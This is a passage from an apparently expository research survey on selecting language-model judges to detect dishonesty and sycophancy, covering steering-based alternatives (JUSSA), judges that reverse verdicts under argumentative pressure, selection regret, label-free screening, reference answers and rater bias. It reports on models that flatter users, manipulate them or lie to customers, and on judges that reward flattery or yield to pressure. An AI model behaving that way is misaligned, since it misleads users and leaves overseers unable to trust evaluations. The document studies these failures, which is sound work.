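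Only some conclusions depended on the choice of judge. All five judges graded stored conversations from three models, and each found more lies when the agent was instructed to deceive than when it had only an incentive. But GPT-5.4-mini's estimates of how often customers detected a lie differed from GPT-5.1's by 27 percentage points on average.

### Giving the judge a more honest answer

A judge that reads one kind review of a poem can't easily tell whether the reviewer liked the poem or was flattering the poet. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, try to make this easier by giving the judge a second answer from the same model. Their method, Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA), depends on a steering vector, a list of numbers that one adds to a model's internal values, or activations, to change its behaviour. It has four steps:

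1. Have the model answer a question twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that provokes dishonesty.
2. From one such example, compute a steering vector that makes the neutral answer more probable even after the provoking prompt.
3. Run the model again with the vector added, which gives a steered alternative to each original answer.
4. Show the judge an original answer beside its alternative, and keep only the score for the original.

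If y is the neutral answer, split into small units of text called tokens, and x is the provoking prompt, step 2 looks for the vector v that minimises

−Σ log P(next token of y | earlier tokens of y, x, v)

The sum runs over all tokens of y. The researchers added the vector at the tenth layer of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

The researchers built two datasets. For sycophancy, the model commented on 300 short poems. The neutral prompt contained "answer objectively", and the provoking one contained "I really like the poem". For manipulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 40 questions for each of 13 categories, such as false credentials and invented scarcity, and the provoking prompts told the model to manipulate the user. In four categories the two answers did not differ reliably, partly because the neutral answers were sometimes manipulative too, so the researchers dropped those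 categories from the main test, which left 360 manipulation pairs.

The judges scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen provoked answer gets a higher dishonesty score than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. These are the results for the smallest and largest versions of GPT-4.1:

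| Judge | Manipulation, alone | Manipulation, JUSSA | Sycophancy, alone | Sycophancy, JUSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

The alternative answers helped the large judge with manipulation and the small judge with sycophancy, but made each worse at the other task. Averaged by category, manipulation scores rose from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

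To explain the losses, Eshuijs and colleagues separated the pairs that each judge had ranked wrongly on its own from those it had ranked correctly. Each cell gives the AUROC without and with JUSSA, followed by the number of pairs.

| Task and judge | Pairs ranked wrongly alone | Pairs ranked correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.492 → 0.630 (128) | 0.980 → 0.785 (232) |
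| Manipulation, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.450 → 0.773 (111) | 0.947 → 0.959 (249) |
| Manipulation, GPT-4.1 | 0.485 → 0.815 (65) | 0.930 → 0.945 (295) |
| Manipulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.440 → 0.808 (80) | 0.949 → 0.962 (280) |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.491 → 0.818 (173) | 0.952 → 0.890 (127) |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.490 → 0.669 (25) | 0.977 → 0.888 (275) |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4.1 | 0.500 → 0.594 (14) | 0.974 → 0.919 (286) |
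| Sycophancy, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.446 → 0.665 (37) | 0.971 → 0.938 (263) |

Every judge improved on the pairs it had ranked wrongly. Part of this improvement is a statistical artefact, because a judge will usually do better on a second attempt at pairs selected for its errors. On the poems, every judge also got worse at pairs it had ranked correctly. GPT-4.1 had only 14 errors to correct on the poems, so its losses outweighed its gains.

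A developer therefore needs labels to find out how many errors a judge makes before deciding whether to use JUSSA. The order of the judges also depended on the task. Among unaided judges, GPT-4.1 ranked the most pairs correctly on both datasets, but Claude 3.5 Haiku beat GPT-4.1 mini on manipulation and lost to it on sycophancy.

Whether a second answer helps depends on how it was produced. On manipulation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.778 when the alternative was another sample from the model, below its 0.846 with no alternative. An alternative from a prompt that asked for honesty raised the score to 0.876, and one produced by steering raised it to 0.911. In a repeat of the experiment with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the score from 0.832 to 0.892.

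The labels in these experiments record which prompt produced an answer. To check whether the labels also reflect manipulation, three people ranked the answers to each of 130 questions. In the nine categories that remained, people rated the provoked answer as more manipulative than the neutral one 92% of the time. But agreement on the full rankings was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23), which Eshuijs and colleagues attribute to real ambiguity and the lopsided distribution of the ratings.

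These questions all came from the manipulation dataset. The researchers inspected the poem reviews themselves and found rather obvious flattery. A judge that penalised every warm review might also do well on those pairs, because the prompt used to provoke flattery probably made the reviews warmer as well as less candid.

The vector may also capture the style of honest answers, such as hedges and disclaimers, and steered answers did more often include a statement that an AI had written them. Eshuijs and colleagues use "honesty" as a convenient label for non-manipulative behaviour and don't measure what the model believes. JUSSA also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

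### Judges that give in to pressure

A judge of sycophancy can be sycophantic itself. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers, then tested whether their verdicts would change. When the judges repeated the comparison, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When the researchers argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. The most effective challenge was claiming that outside experts disagreed.

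The effect was smaller in a fairer test, in which the challenge supported one of the answers regardless of the judge's first verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they moved no closer to the suggested answer than they did after a neutral request.

Both judges would have looked excellent if the test had only repeated the question, so challenging their verdicts adds information. But resistance to challenge can't be the only criterion, because a good judge should change its mind when it is wrong. In the harsher test, the judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that conflicted with human preferences and 45% of those that matched them. Because these rates were close and most verdicts had matched, 64% of the reversals reduced agreement with humans. Dutta and Moharir needed human labels to measure this. They also used general preference benchmarks, so their results don't show how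 judges of honesty would respond. The weakness might never appear in a pipeline where nobody can reply to the judge.

### Selection regret

A developer usually needs one good judge, not a correct ranking of all of them. Selection regret measures the cost of a wrong choice:

selection regret = accuracy of the best available judge − accuracy of the chosen judge

In this hypothetical example, a label-free score has ranked four judges, and the developer picks the first:

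| Judge | Rank by label-free score | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.78 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.86 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |

Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0² + 0²) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Despite this high correlation, the developer chose A over B, so selection regret is 0.86 − 0.78 = 0.08, or 80 more wrong verdicts per 1,000 answers. If the score had swapped C and D instead, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the regret would be zero.

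The score did better here than picking a judge at random, which would give an average regret of 0.115. But four judges are too few to show that this was more than luck, since a random order would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

No published study appears to have ranked judges by label-free criteria and then checked the ranking against withheld labels for honesty or sycophancy. Developers may have made such comparisons internally or reported them in their model documentation. Feng and colleagues compared label-free rankings with labels, but the labels recorded which answer was better in general.

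### Screening judges for a dental coach

The nearest attempt at selecting a judge without labels concerns neither honesty nor sycophancy. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, wanted a judge for a small language model that coaches dental hygiene students. For privacy and cost, the judge had to run on the institution's own computers. They proposed six stages:

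1. Decide what to measure, and leave out anything that a rubric can't define.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare the local judges with commercial ones.
4. Check whether a judge favours models from its own family or models trained on its family's data.
5. See whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge.
6. Compare the remaining judge with experts.

They tested three local judges and two commercial ones on 1,200 answers, using seven metrics, including clinical correctness, safety and invented claims. The answers came from two coaching models, each trained on three amounts of data. Claude Sonnet 5 had written all the training scenarios and reference answers, and no dental expert had checked them.

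The second stage included an unplanned test of the judges. One coaching model reached the length limit in 35 answers, most of which ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Four judges gave these answers much lower relevance scores than the model's other answers. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, scored them almost the same (0.979 compared with 0.992). This is arguably the best evidence in the procedure, because it doesn't depend on agreement between judges. DeShong and colleagues had set no threshold for this test and excluded no judge because of it.

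In the third stage, a local judge passed for a metric if its rank correlation with the commercial judges did not differ detectably from the commercial judges' correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it passed for six of the seven metrics, and Granite passed for one. In the fourth stage, the team found no favouritism that met its criterion. They chose Qwen because its scores were closest overall to those of the commercial judges.

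The standard in the third stage was low. The two commercial judges had a correlation of only 0.34 with each other on safety and 0.58 on correctness, where they agreed most. The rule is also easier to pass with less data, because differences are harder to detect. Gemma passed on relevance with an average correlation of about 0.40, compared with 0.56 between the commercial judges. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, and that they chose the number of metrics a judge had to pass after seeing the results. Any cutoff from two to six would have led to the same decisions.

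A judge can also differ from the others because it is better. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the commercial judges, reported invented claims in 121 of 400 answers, and in 39 of those cases no other judge agreed. It may have raised false alarms or caught errors that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues say they can't tell which without experts.

In the fifth stage, no metric separated the two coaching models under their rule. The sixth stage, the comparison with experts, has not taken place. The procedure can therefore exclude judges with obvious defects, but its selection regret is unknown. None of its metrics measures flattery, although a coach could easily praise a student's wrong decision.

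### A shared taste for agreeable answers

Choosing the judge that most resembles the others is especially risky when judging sycophancy. Many language models are trained on human preferences, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites earlier work showing that such training can reward agreement over accuracy. Judges trained this way may give high scores to the flattering answers they are supposed to detect. Jain and colleagues found a related bias among judges of programming feedback, which shared a tendency to be lenient.

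Suppose five judges each compare 100 pairs of answers. In 70 pairs, both answers are equally agreeable and one is clearly better. In the other 30, the worse answer is more agreeable. Four judges get all 70 right but choose the more agreeable answer in all 30. The fifth makes 10 mistakes in the 70 and none in the 30.

| | Four judges | Fifth judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 ordinary pairs | 70 | 60 |
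| Correct on the 30 flattering pairs | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 100% | 60% |

A developer who chose by agreement would pick one of the four, with a selection regret of 0.20. Methods that weight judges by agreement would have the same problem, because they would give the fifth judge the least influence.

Consistency tests wouldn't help, because the four judges follow a fixed rule, like the judge that always prefers the longer answer. They could also pass a two-sided test that edits facts or formatting. A test that would expose them makes an answer more agreeable without making it better, for instance by adding "You were right to trust your instincts" to advice for someone who was wrong. A judge that raises its score after this edit is rewarding agreeableness.

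Even this test requires someone to decide that the added sentence is unwarranted. That is easy to decide in the case of the user who thinks 91 is prime and harder in the case of the person who lost a job. As with planted explanations, the clearest cases are the least like the ones developers worry about.

### An experiment to test selection

An experiment on choosing judges should begin with a dozen or more judges from several model families, closer to one another in general ability than the thirteen that Feng and colleagues ranked. The researchers would compute each label-free score and publish the resulting choices before looking at the labels.

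The labels should cover at least three kinds of item. For honesty, the researchers could use statements that contradict a belief the model expressed elsewhere, as in MASK and KnownLieBench. For factual sycophancy, they could use questions with known answers, asked with and without the user's opinion. For personal advice, they would need warm and cold versions of both sound and unsound replies, so that a judge couldn't succeed by penalising warmth. Several people should label each piece of advice, first judging whether it is sound and then whether the validation is appropriate. If they still disagree, the researchers should record the split rather than force a single answer.

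The number of labels depends on how small a regret the researchers want to detect. Let δ be the difference in accuracy between two judges, and d the share of items on which exactly one of them is right. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of items is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For δ = 0.08 and d = 0.3, this gives about 360 items. KnownLieBench's 60 items are therefore too few to reliably detect a regret as large as the one in the example with judges A to D.

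The researchers would report selection regret separately for each kind of item, because the judge that is best at detecting lies may be poor at evaluating advice. They would also compare it with the regret from simpler methods, such as picking a judge at random or by its score on a general benchmark. If the general benchmark led to equally good choices, the label-free tests would not improve the choice of judge, though they might still expose individual faults.

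## How far do a few human labels go?

If people label a random sample of items, a developer can estimate a judge's accuracy and how far off that estimate is likely to be. No label-free criterion provides this. The labels also have to come from the task the judge will be used for, because judges that match people on one task may not match them on another. Bavaresco (2025), whose JUDGE-BENCH collects over 70,000 examples with human judgments, recommends checking a judge against task-specific labels before using it.

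### Two judges on the same 100 items

Suppose judge A matches the human label on 84 of 100 randomly chosen items, and judge B on 78. The 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy runs from about 76% to 90%, and the one for B's from about 69% to 85%. The intervals overlap, so the gap might seem to be luck. But both judges saw the same items, and the gap comes entirely from those on which exactly one of them was right. Here are three ways to get the same two scores:

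| Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | 95% interval for the gap (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 1 to 11 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 0 to 12 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 12 | 4 | −5 to 17 | 0.36 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the judges were equally accurate. In the first row, B makes all of A's mistakes and six more, which is fairly convincing evidence that A is better. In the last row, the judges differ on 30 items, and an 18–12 split could easily happen by chance. Shared errors make it easier to tell which of two judges is better, although they make a panel of judges less informative.

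The same reasoning reduces the number of labels needed. If verdicts are "yes" or "no", two judges that agree on an item are both right or both wrong, so labeling it can't change the gap in accuracy between them. By the sample-size formula for selection regret, detecting a gap of 6 points takes about 650 items if the judges differ on 30% of them, but people would need to label only those 195 or so. These labels show which judge is better but not how accurate either one is, because the unlabeled items could contain many shared errors.

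Choosing among several judges adds another source of error, because the winner's score is partly due to luck. If five judges all had an accuracy of 80% and made independent errors on 60 items, the best of them would score about 86% on average. A developer therefore needs fresh items to estimate the winner's accuracy. The same applies after adjusting a judge's prompt. In *FormBharo* (2026), a voice agent project that helps people in rural India fill in forms, the team revised its judges' prompts until they matched the human labels on 50 tests, then tried the final prompts on 50 new tests, where the judges matched every label. But a judge that makes no errors on 50 items could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, and the team acknowledges that the set is small.

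A single judge chosen with labels can compete with a panel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate individual judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. The paper notes that this comparison favours the individual judge, because the researchers picked it using the same pairs they compared it on. Jury-on-Demand, a 2025 method, uses labels to train predictors of when each judge will agree with people, then chooses a panel for each item. This could help if judges have different strengths, but learning where each judge is reliable takes more labels than estimating each judge's overall accuracy.

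### Choosing which items to label

A random sample of 20 items may happen to contain mostly easy ones. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to avoid such unlucky samples. They want to estimate how well a judge's scores agree with human scores over a whole dataset, and their method works like this:

1. Have the judge and several other models score every item.
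2. Measure the judge's average agreement with the other models over the whole dataset. Say it is 0.70.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and measure the same agreement within each.
4. Choose the subset whose value is closest to 0.70 and have people label it.
5. Use the judge's agreement with people on that subset as the estimate for the whole dataset.

The method assumes that a subset which represents the agreement between models well will also represent the agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Rank the C candidate subsets by how close each would bring the estimate to the true human–judge agreement, with 1 for the closest. Then

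chance of beating a random subset = 1 − (expected rank of the chosen subset) / (C + 1)

A random choice among 20 candidates has an expected rank of 10.5 and wins half the time. Metric Match wins more often than that only if its expected rank is below 10.5.

Unell and colleagues tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 labelled items and four measures of agreement. With Metric Match, the estimation error was 18.7% lower on average than with random subsets, and reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer annotations. In one medical example, it needed 25 annotations instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 if an expert charged $500 an hour and spent five minutes on each.

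These are averages, and the advantage in a single use is small. Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, but in only 53.8% of individual trials. By the formula above, a 53.8% win rate corresponds to an expected rank of about 9.7 instead of 10.5. The method probably helps mainly by avoiding some very unrepresentative subsets.

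Metric Match can also increase the error. For one set of ratings of medical summaries, the judges' agreement with people was close to zero, and Metric Match had the lower average error in only 10% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the measure. When weak models helped choose the items for a strong judge, the error was 18% to 47% higher than with random selection. A developer can't easily rule out low agreement beforehand, because the labels are collected to measure it.

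Metric Match doesn't choose its subset at random, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Unell and colleagues accept possible bias in return for a smaller average error. They also caution against confusing agreement with accuracy and leave the choice of the best judge to others.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know how good the judge is, only how often a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the judge's verdicts on many answers with human labels on a few. If the judge has assessed N answers and people have labelled a random n of them, the estimate is

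estimated rate = (judge's acceptance rate on all N) + (average of human label − judge's verdict on the n)

where "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. On 100 of them, the judge accepts 67 and people accept 54. The correction is −13 points, so the estimate is 53%.

People alone would have given 54%, so the benefit has to come from a smaller random error. When N is very large, the standard errors are approximately

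with the judge: √(Var(label − verdict) / n)

with labels only: √(Var(label) / n)

The judge helps only if its errors vary less than the labels do, and a realistic case shows that this isn't guaranteed. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. The right answers follow from a database of 45,441 device records, so a program could check every verdict. A question-answering system that could query the database got 52.6% of its answers right, but the judge accepted 66.4%.

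The reported figures imply that the judge was wrong on about 30% of these answers. The variance is then about 0.285 for the judge's errors and 0.249 for the correct labels. With 100 labels, the standard error would be 5.3 percentage points with the judge and 5.0 without it. Correcting the judge's scores with these labels would remove its bias, but the estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the labels alone.

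Giving the judge's verdicts less weight avoids the loss. If r is the correlation between verdict and label, the best weight reduces the variance to (1 − r²) times its value with labels alone. Here r is about 0.40, so the judge would replace about 16% of the labels. A better judge would replace more of them, 81% at r = 0.9.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average of a judge's verdicts but doesn't change the individual verdicts. It also requires people to label a random sample of answers, so labelling only the answers the judge is uncertain about would give the wrong correction.

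### Giving the judge a reference answer

People can also write a correct answer to each question as a reference for the judge to compare models' answers with. Writing a reference may take longer than labelling one answer, but it can be used for every model that answers the question.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions with reference answers written by financial professionals, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. Five of the models then served as judges. Without a reference, they agreed well with the human marks only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement with them (kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it compared two answers using its own answer as the reference.

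The quality of the reference mattered a great deal. These are the kappas on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference given to the judge | All questions | Judge answered correctly | Judge answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Altered to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

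A correct reference helped most on questions the judge lacked the knowledge to answer, and a small model with a human reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one. But a wrong reference was worse overall than none. This is a practical risk, because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

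Newer models haven't removed the need for references. Han and colleagues tested three judges on 4,530 answers, about 20% of which were correct:

| Judge | Kappa with the right answer | Kappa without it | Wrong answers accepted, with / without | Right answers rejected, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 0.1% / 11.1% | 2.3% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 10.3% / 45.7% | 16.6% / 41.1% |
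| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 17.0% / 58.0% | 7.3% / 22.4% |

Showing Opus the passages that the tested systems had retrieved raised its kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576. Many questions required something like a median over many articles, which a few passages can't confirm. Without the right answers, both Qwen judges ranked a system that answered from memory first of six, although it was the worst, and right only 4.2% of the time. Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same when Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded again without the answer key.

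Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They examined the judges' knowledge of the task, and varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. They concluded that judges can be too lenient without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that scores without a reference cluster near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own. The Qwen judges fit this pattern, but Opus fits it less well because it rejected nearly a third of the right answers. Opus was lenient mainly towards the system that queried the database, accepting 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. Leniency may therefore depend on how authoritative an answer looks.

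A judge doesn't always follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A correct reference could cause the same conflict if the judge has learned a common misconception.

References are also less suitable when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect items, from 0.645 to 0.919 on one task. But on summaries, a reference seemed to make the judge mark correct sentences as wrong more often. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the increase was statistically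 significant under only one of two scoring methods.

A reference answer is more useful for detecting sycophancy when the question has one correct answer. If a model agrees with a user that 91 is prime, a judge can catch the error using a reference that gives 91 as 7 × 13. When a user has lost a job, many replies could be good, and a judge given a counsellor's reply as the reference might penalise another good reply for being warmer or more direct.

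### Items with more than one defensible label

Krumdick and colleagues left out 14% of the answers because the annotators reached no consensus or weren't sure. Excluding such answers is reasonable for questions designed to have one right answer, but for personal advice it would remove many of the cases that a developer cares about.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Most labelling tasks force the rater to pick one. Suppose ten people decide whether the comfort in a reply is appropriate or excessive, and they split five to five. The votes would be the same whether each half thought the other was wrong or all ten found both labels defensible and picked one more or less arbitrarily.

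Forced choices can therefore select the wrong judge. In this hypothetical example, 60 of 100 replies have one correct label and 40 could reasonably get either. When forced to choose, the raters call all 40 "appropriate":

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 50 | 60 |
| Calls the other 40 "appropriate" | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 90% | 70% |
| Verdicts that are defensible | 90% | 100% |

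A developer who relied on the forced choices would pick P just because it resolves the ambiguous cases the way the raters do, even though only P gives any wrong verdicts.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Raters can then choose both labels when both seem defensible, and a judge isn't penalized for choosing either. However, an item that allows every label no longer helps to distinguish the judges. The choice of judge still matters for such items. On the 40 ambiguous replies, Q reports 30 cases of excessive comfort and P reports none, so the two would give very different estimates of how much a chatbot flatters. A developer has to define "excessive" more precisely to get a single rate, or else report a range.

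The choice of labeller can also favour one side of a comparison. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compared two annotators with two sets of official labels in six languages. The same annotator agreed more with one set in all six languages, but neither annotator consistently agreed more with the other set. The ranking of two judges could likewise depend on whose labels are used.

### Raters who like being agreed with

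Response sets allow for ambiguity, but they don't correct a bias that the raters share. People may rate a reply higher because it agrees with them, and surface features partly predict their votes on MT-Bench. If the raters prefer flattery, their labels will favour automated judges that score flattering replies highly.

Suppose two automated judges and a group of human raters pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs. In 80 ordinary pairs, the raters are always right, and both judges are right on the same 70. In the other 20, the worse answer is more flattering. The raters prefer it in 15 of these, the first judge in all 20, and the second judge in none. The first judge therefore agrees with the raters on 85 pairs and the second on 75, but their true accuracies are 70% and 90%. The judges differ on 20 pairs, and the raters side with the first judge on 15 of them, which gives a p-value of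 0.04. The developer would have statistically significant evidence for the worse judge, and more labels of the same kind would strengthen that evidence.

Prediction-powered inference would have the same problem, because it corrects the judge towards the raters. The regression that adjusts for lenient judges would too, if the labels that set its scale were also lenient. Agreement among the raters would not help either, because raters who all like flattery would still agree.

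Choosing the raters carefully can reduce this bias. Someone who asked for advice may be the best judge of whether a reply was comforting, but is a poor judge of whether it was too agreeable. An outsider has less reason to want the user to be right, but may still share the user's opinion. A developer could test for this by showing the same reply to people who share the user's view and people who don't. If the first group calls the advice sound much more often, some of the labels depend on whether the rater agrees with the user. This doesn't show which group is right, since people who share the user's view may have good reasons for it. Questions with known answers, such as whether 91 is prime, can show how often each group accepts a false claim that it likes, but people may be easier to flatter about their own lives than about arithmetic.
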